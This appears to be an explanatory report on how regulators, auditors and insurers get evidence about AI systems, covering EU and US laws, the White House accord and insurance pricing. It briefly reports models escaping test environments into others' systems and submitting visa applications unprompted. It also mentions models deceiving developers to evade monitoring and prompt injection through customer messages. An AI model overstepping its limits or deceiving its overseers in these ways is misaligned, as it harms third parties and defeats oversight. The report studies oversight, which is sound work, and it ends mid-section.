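# Transparency and audit tools for regulators and insurers assessing AI systems

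## Why outsiders need evidence about AI systems, and what an audit is

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated claims, rules or standards. Regulators, insurers and large customers ask for audits because they have to make decisions about systems they did not build and mostly cannot look inside. The methods and much of the vocabulary come from older fields such as accountancy, product testing and factory inspection. It is still unclear whether these methods work as well on AI, and there is little direct evidence.

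### The information gap

The company that develops an AI system knows what data went into it, which tests it failed and what staff changed before release. Outsiders see only the product and what the company chooses to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run) on 100 items that a developer could disclose. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, since the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added new companies. But some developers did disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used in its training, but in 2025 it did not. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM down to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, which suggests that low disclosure is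 largely a company's choice rather than a result of the technology.

Developers disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens once people use the model. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to rerun the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model trained on those questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

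Public information is also patchy for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks such as updating a database or making a payment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. The team worked from public documents and letters to the companies, and did no testing itself. It gave the companies four weeks to correct its entries and received substantive comments on four agents. Of 240 entries on safety, 135 were blank. The team found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23. A blank does not prove that nobody ran a test, but an outsider with a decision to make cannot tell an unpublished test from one that never happened.

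Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders would not have enough evidence even if developers published more. Some details should stay secret because they would help an attacker, many mean little to readers without the expertise to interpret them, and a company reporting on itself can soften or omit bad results. They want independent experts to examine the non-public material and publish conclusions. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they have a stake in this proposal. Their concern about omitted results holds regardless, because readers cannot tell from a published report alone what was left out.

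### A refund agent, and what each party must decide about it

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads each customer's message and order history, then approves or refuses the request. It decides 50,000 requests a month, each for up to $500, so up to $25 million a month depends on its decisions. The retailer set up the agent on a software company's platform, which runs on a model trained by a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

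Even the retailer is partly an outsider here. Staufer and colleagues describe the same split in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents: the platform company cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model.

A regulator must decide whether the retailer is keeping a rule or, for some systems, whether a release is acceptable at all. About the refund agent it would ask:

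- Does the agent refuse refunds that the law guarantees?
- Does it turn down some groups of customers more often than others with equally good claims?
- Do customers know that no human read their request, and can they get one to look again?

Average accuracy does not answer these questions. An agent that handles 50,000 requests a month and is right 99% of the time still gets 500 wrong, and the regulator has good reason to care whether those errors are random or mostly affect people who write poor English.

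An insurer must decide whether to cover the losses, on what terms and at what price, a decision known as underwriting. It would ask:

- How often does the agent pay out wrongly, and how much?
- Do the errors come singly or all at once?
- Who can stop the agent, and how quickly would they notice a fault?
- Can a customer trick it, for instance by hiding instructions in a message that the model will read?

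Whether errors cluster is probably the most important question. If 1% of requests go wrong at the full $500 each, the retailer loses $250,000 a month, which it can budget for. But a faulty update that approves every request could cost up to $830,000 in a day, at roughly 1,670 requests a day, whereas a human clerk who misreads the policy gets only their own cases wrong. An insurer without answers may charge everyone for the worst case, which drives away careful customers (adverse selection), or refuse the risk. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers already exclude AI-related harms altogether.

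An auditor has the narrower job of deciding whether a claim is true. Say the retailer claims that the agent follows the written refund policy in at least 99% of cases. The auditor would ask:

- Which version of the agent, and of the policy, does the claim cover?
- Does the log hold every decision?
- Who picks the cases for review?

With a complete log, an auditor can draw 299 decisions at random and check them for errors. If the true error rate were above 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be under 5%, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is about 0.0495. Finding none is therefore fair support for the claim, though it would be very little support if the retailer had picked the 299 cases itself.

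Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. That seems too strong for the refund agent. A random sample of its decisions can establish last month's error rate regardless of how the model works internally. But the sample cannot support a prediction about next month, after the developer has changed the model.

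### Audits, evaluations, inspections and certificates

People in AI policy often use the terms auditing, evaluation, impact assessment and red-teaming (attacking a system to expose its faults) interchangeably, Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington. The older field of conformity assessment, which checks products and organisations against requirements, has firmer definitions. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) set them out in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, written for the US standards agency NIST, following the international standard ISO/IEC 17000.

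That standard defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, documented process" for obtaining records and other information and judging objectively how far they show that an organisation or product meets its requirements. An audit therefore needs a claim, rule or standard to compare this evidence with.

An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves, and it doesn't have to end in a verdict. For example, an evaluator could give the refund agent 1,000 invented requests and count its mistakes. The evaluation becomes part of an audit when someone compares that count with the retailer's 99% claim.

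Inspection means examining a product, process or installation to see whether it meets requirements, often with some professional judgement, as when an official checks a building against the building code. The result normally covers only the items the inspector saw, or the batch they came from. The term is used more broadly in AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes "regulatory inspection" of an algorithm as a check of its compliance by regulators or auditors, which is close to an audit.

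Certification is a statement by an independent body, based on tests, inspections or audits, that something meets the requirements. According to the American National Standards Institute's Standards Portal, a manufacturer may test its own goods and declare that they conform, but it cannot certify them. A certificate covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps point out that if the standard for a coffee pot covers only the cord, nobody has checked the heating element. Staufer and colleagues found that makers of business agents mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security, which raises the same problem. An insurer can infer from an information-security certificate that the refund platform takes some care of customer data, but not that its refund decisions are right.

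Who does an audit matters as much as what they check. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks a supplier, usually against the contract. A third-party audit is done by a body independent of both, though the developer often pays for it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies the third-party label both to US Food and Drug Administration officials who examine a medical AI tool before it goes on sale and to a non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar, even though a company can choose its consultant but not its regulator. Bogen's questions are therefore more useful than the label for judging an audit. They cover whether the company controls which systems the auditor examines, what the auditor may ask, and how much of the answer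 becomes public.

Journalists and academics don't fit easily into this scheme. Raji and colleagues credit them with some of the most striking discoveries of biased algorithms, but note that their work is not conventionally considered auditing.

### Transparency and auditability

Transparency means that information about a system is available. Auditability means that the system and its records can be independently checked. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish these from each other and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. They argue that transparency helps an auditor, but that a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent.

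Transparency and auditability can exist without each other. Imagine that the retailer publishes the agent's instructions, the refund policy, the name of the model and a monthly approval rate, but keeps no record of individual requests. The retailer is being transparent, but nobody can check the approval rate. Now imagine a competitor that publishes nothing but stores every request, along with the decision and the versions of the agent and the policy in force at the time, and lets an auditor select cases from these records. That system is auditable even though the public knows nothing about it. Financial auditors similarly work from records that most investors never see. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, also says that auditability need not require a company to open its business model or intellectual property to everyone.

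The secretive competitor asks the public to trust the auditor. How much trust is justified depends on the auditor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) discusses three kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, and outside-the-box access covers the records and staff around the model.

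### How an audit could make a system safer

An audit prevents harm only if people act on its findings. The auditor has to get access, find a fault and report it to somebody with the power to correct it. For example, the auditor might find in the log that the refund agent refuses valid requests in Spanish twice as often as valid requests in English. The retailer then adds a translation step, and wrongful refusals fall.

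Any of the five links can break. The log may have gaps, or the sample may hold too few Spanish messages for the difference to show. A confidentiality clause may keep the report from the regulator. The translation step may lose the detail that made a claim valid. The retailer may file the report away without acting on it. Raji and colleagues warn that companies can ignore audit results, or use a good result to cover a deeper failure. Their example is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method while facing legal action over how it had collected its pictures of faces. If each link independently held 80% of the time, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time.

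Bogen observes that nearly all the stated goals of AI assessment assume institutions will reduce the risks an assessor detects, but that ideas about what would make them do so differ widely. This assumption is the least examined part of the case for audits. There is some direct evidence on it, and it is mixed. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then addressed. Whether this reduced harm to users remains unknown. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, points to a New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

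Audits might also lead to safer systems even when the auditor finds nothing. A developer that expects outside review may fix faults beforehand, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and a retailer may do so in the hope of cheaper insurance. This makes a clean audit hard to interpret, because it can mean that faults were fixed in advance or that the auditor saw too little to find them.

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain for AI. Researchers can best isolate cause and effect by assigning audits or inspections at random, but they have done this mainly in factories and other workplaces.

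| Kind of evidence | Links it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal argument | Access and finding: which faults an auditor could detect in principle | Whether auditors detect them in practice |
| Controlled experiment | Potentially every link, if researchers follow the audited organisations for long enough | Whether results from pollution control or workplace safety carry over to AI |
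| Observation of audit rules in force | Report and correction: what organisations publish and change | Whether the rule caused the change |
| Insurance claims data | Fewer harms, counted as losses | Harms for which nobody claims, and differences between firms that accept inspection and firms that do not |
| Case reports | Access, finding, report and correction in a single instance | How often the same thing happens, since the parties choose which cases to publish |

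## What regulators can demand: the evidence of laws and official forms

Insurers and customers can ask a developer for evidence and refuse to do business without it, but regulators can compel it to the extent the law allows. Most AI laws passed so far make developers write their own account of a system, and some make them publish part of it. The laws differ more in who may check that account. EU authorities will be able to inspect training data and sometimes source code. Illinois will require an outside auditor from 2028. California and New York rely mainly on publication and fines, and the US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary commitments.

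### The EU's file on high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires the most paperwork for two groups of "high-risk" systems. One covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The other covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Refund decisions are in neither group, so the retailer's agent would not have these duties, although customers would still have to be told that they were dealing with a machine. If the retailer used the same agent to screen job applicants, the agent would be high-risk, and Article 25 could give the retailer the same responsibilities as if it had developed the system.

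Under Article 11, the provider (the Act's word for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name) must write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. The provider has to describe:

- the system's purpose, versions, hardware and instructions for use
- how it was built, including the main design choices, what the system optimises for and any third-party models inside it
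- the training data, where it came from, and how staff selected, labelled and cleaned it
- the tests and their results, with test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed
- accuracy overall and for the particular groups of people on whom the system will be used
- foreseeable harms, human oversight, later changes and the plan for monitoring the system after sale

This would answer several of a regulator's questions about a hiring agent. For example, the figures for particular groups would show whether the agent does worse on applicants who write poor English, if the provider tested for this.

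For most Annex III uses, though, the provider checks its own conformity and signs a declaration, and no outsider reads the file before the system goes on sale. The provider keeps the file for ten years and hands it over if a national authority makes a reasoned request. But some biometric systems need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

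Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, their main power to check AI systems. They get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have found that tests and checks of the data and documents were not enough.

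Such tight limits on access to source code may be misplaced, because the code that runs a large neural network can be short and fairly standard. Most of what determines the network's answers is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Article 74 does not mention them. Under Annex VII, a notified body can get access to the trained model and its parameters as a last resort, but a market surveillance authority would probably have to rely on its more general powers to demand technical information. Access to the weights matters most when a fault does not show up in test results.

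Providers must also report serious incidents to the national authority. Article 73 gives them 15 days at most from learning of the incident, ten if somebody has died and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The Act also has articles on automatic logging, and the logs should help establish what happened. Fines for breaking a provider's duties go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving authorities misleading information, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%.

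None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the EU adopted in June 2026, moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. So nobody will know before 2028 whether authorities often ask for these files, or whether they have the staff to understand them.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

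The Act has separate rules for the model underneath the refund agent. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also publish a summary of their training data and give information to businesses that build on the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

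The software company behind the refund platform would benefit from the duty to inform businesses, but perhaps only a little. The information is supposed to give the company a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes permitted uses, input formats and the type and origin of training data, but not test results.

Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It provides forms that companies can use to meet these duties, though they can show compliance in other ways. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code has two main documents for regulators.

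The Model Documentation Form is a template of a few pages that covers the model's architecture and size, its distribution and intended uses, its training process and data, and the computing power and energy used. Columns mark which answers are for the AI Office, national authorities or businesses that build on the model. The developer fills in the form for each model and keeps old versions for ten years. The authorities see their part only if they ask for it.

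The Safety and Security Model Report covers only models with systemic risk, and the developer sends it without being asked. It is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer has to explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, how much safety margin it left, and what conditions would invalidate its reasoning. It also attaches reports from independent outside evaluators or explains why it has none. The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 working days longer if it supplies an interim version.

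For each relevant test, the report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. These help officials understand what the test measured, but give little evidence of how often the model fails. If 1% of its answers were dangerous, a random sample of five would include no dangerous answers about 95% of the time. The Code lets the AI Office ask for a larger sample, which the Office would need to check a failure rate.

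Under Article 91, the AI Office can also demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's ordinary programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which is probably broad enough to cover white-box access. The Commission can then require fixes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for refusing access.

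On paper, the Commission's checking power is the strongest in any regime compared here, because officials can run their own tests and do not have to trust the developer's choice of evaluator. The Commission has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Three state laws with one template

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws share most of their definitions and thresholds, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

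They cover frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the EU's presumption. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies can easily count operations, and the count is fairly easy to verify, but it only measures how much computation went into training, which is an imperfect guide to what the model can do. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build a dangerous model below the threshold.

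The laws are also about catastrophes. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A refund agent that wastes $250,000 a month, or turns away customers who write in Spanish, falls far below this threshold. The retailer's regulator and insurer would learn almost nothing about it from documents that the model's developer files under these laws.

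Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they identify and address catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights, and use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments and the extent of third-party involvement. In Illinois, developers can meet this requirement with a system card, the report many already publish at release, if it contains the required information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

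*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is meant to reduce this problem by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safeguards, and government bodies then verify the claims. This order is sensible, but the law provides far more for disclosure than for verification. It requires no audit and gives officials no express right to test a model. Much also depends on how California carries out the law, including how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports officials should look at first. The report is meant to guide those choices. Its team included people who have since moved to Anthropic and to the California agency that receives the incident reports.

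#### Incident reports

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If a developer there finds an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

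These deadlines are short, but few events will trigger them. The Illinois General Assembly defined four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

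Many worrying events would not have to be reported under the Illinois rule. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Unless somebody was hurt, or the model had deceived Anthropic in the way the law describes, the company could probably have legally withheld such a case from the state. An insurer or regulator who wants to learn from near misses would need a much wider definition of a reportable incident.

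Every frontier developer in Illinois has to report critical incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so.

#### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York have no equivalent (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). New York City already requires audits of hiring tools, but that law is narrower. The Illinois audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The duty to publish a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors may be examining documents only months old.

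The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have shown competence, including experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. These rules address the crudest conflicts of interest, but not the auditor's wish to be hired again the next year. They also do not clearly stop a firm from auditing safeguards it helped design, though it must list its conflicts and how it manages them.

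The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. But the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The law does not mention access to the model itself, and does not specify who decides what is necessary if the two sides disagree. An auditor who wants to rerun a safety test may have to argue that the model counts as "materials".

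That probably follows from the audit's purpose. The auditor has to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. The auditor also assesses internal controls, explains any important departures from the rules and recommends improvements. The audit could therefore establish that a company ran the tests its framework promised without establishing that the tests were good or that the model is safe. A company that promises little will find it easier to comply, although it must publish its promises, so critics can read them.

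The law refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for financial accounts, but auditors of frontier AI have much less to refer to. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Two competent auditors could therefore reasonably reach different conclusions about the same company.

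Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Even if these officials ask for the report, the law entitles them only to a redacted version. Another part of the law exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to have some. Under the law as written, though, the auditor may see more than the state that ordered the audit. An attorney general who suspects that a redaction hides a serious finding would presumably have to use general investigative powers or go to court.

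The state fines are small for large developers. Illinois and New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a first fine in Illinois would be at most 0.002% of revenue. A 3% fine under EU law would be $1.5 billion. Bad publicity and lawsuits may worry a large developer more than the fine, and both depend on how much of the audit becomes public.

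#### Other states

Two more states have taken steps towards AI audits in 2026 without requiring any. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on several of the bills, describes these steps in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. By its account, a Virginia law, HB 797, directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license independent AI auditors. In California, according to the same article, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from selling or carrying out AI audits.

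Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors, while California would register auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. If the standards are ready before 2028, Illinois auditors could use them, since state law already requires auditors to follow best practice.

### Federal promises

The federal government asks for more access than the states do, but compliance is mostly voluntary. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also provides for classified benchmarks,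 according to AGORA's summary of *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order called for a voluntary framework for testing these models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials announced in August that the framework was finished but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Forlini (2026) added in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with selected companies. A group of advocacy organisations asked the president to release it in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

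Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those risks are a weaker reason to hide the whole procedure. An insurer who knows only that the government tested a model cannot tell what officials looked for or what would have counted as failure, so the test is of little use for underwriting.

#### The White House accord

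On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord on what the president now calls "super intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency story that reproduces much of the text, sets out its "four layers of controls and audits":

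1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) during training and use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the company must also make sure that its models do not break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
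4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This structure is reasonable, and banks and listed companies use something like it. Its main weakness is that the outside auditor checks whether controls work "as intended", which means as the company itself intended, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. The accord also lets companies choose an evaluator instead of an auditor, and an evaluation need not end in a verdict. The findings go to a board committee, and none of the four layers sends them to a regulator, an insurer or the public.

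The companies' commitments initially had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. By then they must also set up the internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. They must set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a first board committee meeting by the same date. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

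Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm to examine a narrow set of controls that the firm had helped design, and customers could mistake a good report for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain from such rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. The Illinois law shows that even a few sentences on ownership and fees can rule out some bad arrangements.

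The accord's defenders have not really answered this. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, emphasised the several layers of auditing and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Extra layers make a fault more likely to be found, but they help less if the company picks all the auditors. Trump called the accord morally binding and argued that AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reports.

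The better defence of the White House accord is that its details can be settled later. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law might make sense. Daws (2026) notes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the government may also let them found a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could set qualifications for auditors. Until it does, an insurer who has not read the auditor's report should give little weight to the phrase "independently audited under the White House accord".

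In October, the task force behind the accord also told AI companies to report rogue behavior by their models, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The request was prompted by an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Such an incident would probably not count as a critical safety incident in Illinois, so the federal request could cover near misses that the state laws leave out.

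#### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a pending bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before release and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. That would give US officials clearer access to weights than EU authorities have. The VET Artificial Intelligence Act, also pending, is much milder. It would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors, and would set up a committee to recommend criteria for certifying them. The two bills address different problems, and the VET Act comes closer to meeting Desai's objection.

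### How insurance supervisors question insurers

Insurers also use AI themselves to set prices, choose customers and handle claims. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, has drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool to help regulators examine this use. The tool does not deal with the AI risks that insurers cover for other companies. It is worth studying because it divides the examination into stages, and an examiner can stop early if an insurer's use of AI looks minor.

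The tool has four forms:

- Exhibit A asks how much AI the insurer uses. The insurer counts its systems in each part of the business and states how many affect consumers or could have a material effect on its finances.
- Exhibit B asks who is in charge. It covers policies, oversight by the board and senior staff, testing and the control of outside suppliers, as a narrative or a checklist.
- Exhibit C asks for details of high-risk systems, such as what each one does, who built it, how the insurer tests it and what part people play in its decisions.
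- Exhibit D asks what types of data go into the models and whether they come from the insurer or from someone else.

If the refund agent handled insurance claims, Exhibit A would show that it existed and Exhibit C would give the date of its last test. None of the forms would show whether the agent had decided a particular claim correctly. An examiner would have to sample claims to find that out, which state insurance examiners can already do under their ordinary powers to inspect an insurer's records. These powers make the tool more effective than its questions alone would, because an insurer has to assume that someone may check its answers.

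Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Florida and Pennsylvania, took part in a pilot in 2026. Such a pilot can show whether insurers can fill in the forms and whether examiners find the answers useful. Because it is short and has no comparison group, it cannot show whether questioning insurers makes their AI fairer or more accurate.

The table compares the regimes by what outsiders receive and how they can check it.

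| Regime | Who must supply evidence | What they supply | Deadline for serious incidents | Who can check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of listed uses and regulated products | Annex IV file, on request | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities, with access to data and, as a last resort, source code | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
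| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Documentation on request; a Model Report at release from those who signed the Code | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, which can test the model or appoint experts | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework and transparency reports | 15 days | Attorney general, through the courts; no audit | $1 million per violation |
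| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same thresholds | Published framework and transparency reports | 72 hours | State officials; no audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | Same thresholds | Published framework, transparency reports and redacted audit report | 72 hours; 24 if there is imminent danger | Annual auditor whom the developer hires, with access to unredacted documents | $1 million, then $3 million |
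| White House accord | Six signatories | Reports to a committee of the company's own board | None | External auditor or evaluator whom the company hires | None |
| NAIC evaluation tool (2026 pilot) | Insurers in twelve states | Exhibits A to D, as the examiner requests | None | State insurance examiners | None of its own |

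## What insurers and auditors ask for: policy terms, certification standards and interviews

Insurers lack a regulator's powers, so they get good evidence only when customers can get better terms by supplying it. In 2026 insurers, brokers and certifiers published detailed ideas about what they want to see from companies that use AI agents. They based these ideas on few paid claims, and many of them hope to sell the insurance or certificates.

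### What an insurer has to estimate

To set a price, an insurer estimates how often losses will happen (frequency), how much each will cost (severity) and how likely it is that many clients will suffer the same failure at once (accumulation risk).

To estimate how often losses will occur, an insurer needs an error rate and a measure of use. The refund agent handles 600,000 requests a year. If it wrongly pays one request in 3,000, and the average wrongful payment is $100, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. Insurers often judge exposure by a client's revenue, which might not change if a retailer doubled the agent's workload. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that premiums should be based on use instead. It estimates from public data that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per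 unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. It warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, and others work for insurers and brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon.

The most useful facts for estimating severity are often simple: the cap on each refund, any daily limit on the total, and how fast someone can stop the agent. Past claims also help, because a data leak costs much the same whether a clerk or an agent caused it. Trout and colleagues would add attack tests, which show how much a hostile customer could extract. They believe the worst losses are growing, from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

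To assess accumulation risk, an insurer has to know which model, cloud service and agent platform each of its clients relies on, and no single client can supply all of that information. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80% of the business market for foundation models.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance per year of a runaway day that costs $800,000. Expected claims total $8 million a year. If the failures are independent, about ten retailers will claim each year, and a total above $16 million is very unlikely. But if the failures would all come from one faulty model update, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $800 million in the other.

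Selling more policies does not solve this. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss approaches q(1 − q)d² rather than zero. Here q is the chance of the common failure and d is how much it adds to the expected loss per client. In the example, that gives a standard deviation of about $80,000 per policy, ten times the expected loss.

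### Adverse selection and moral hazard

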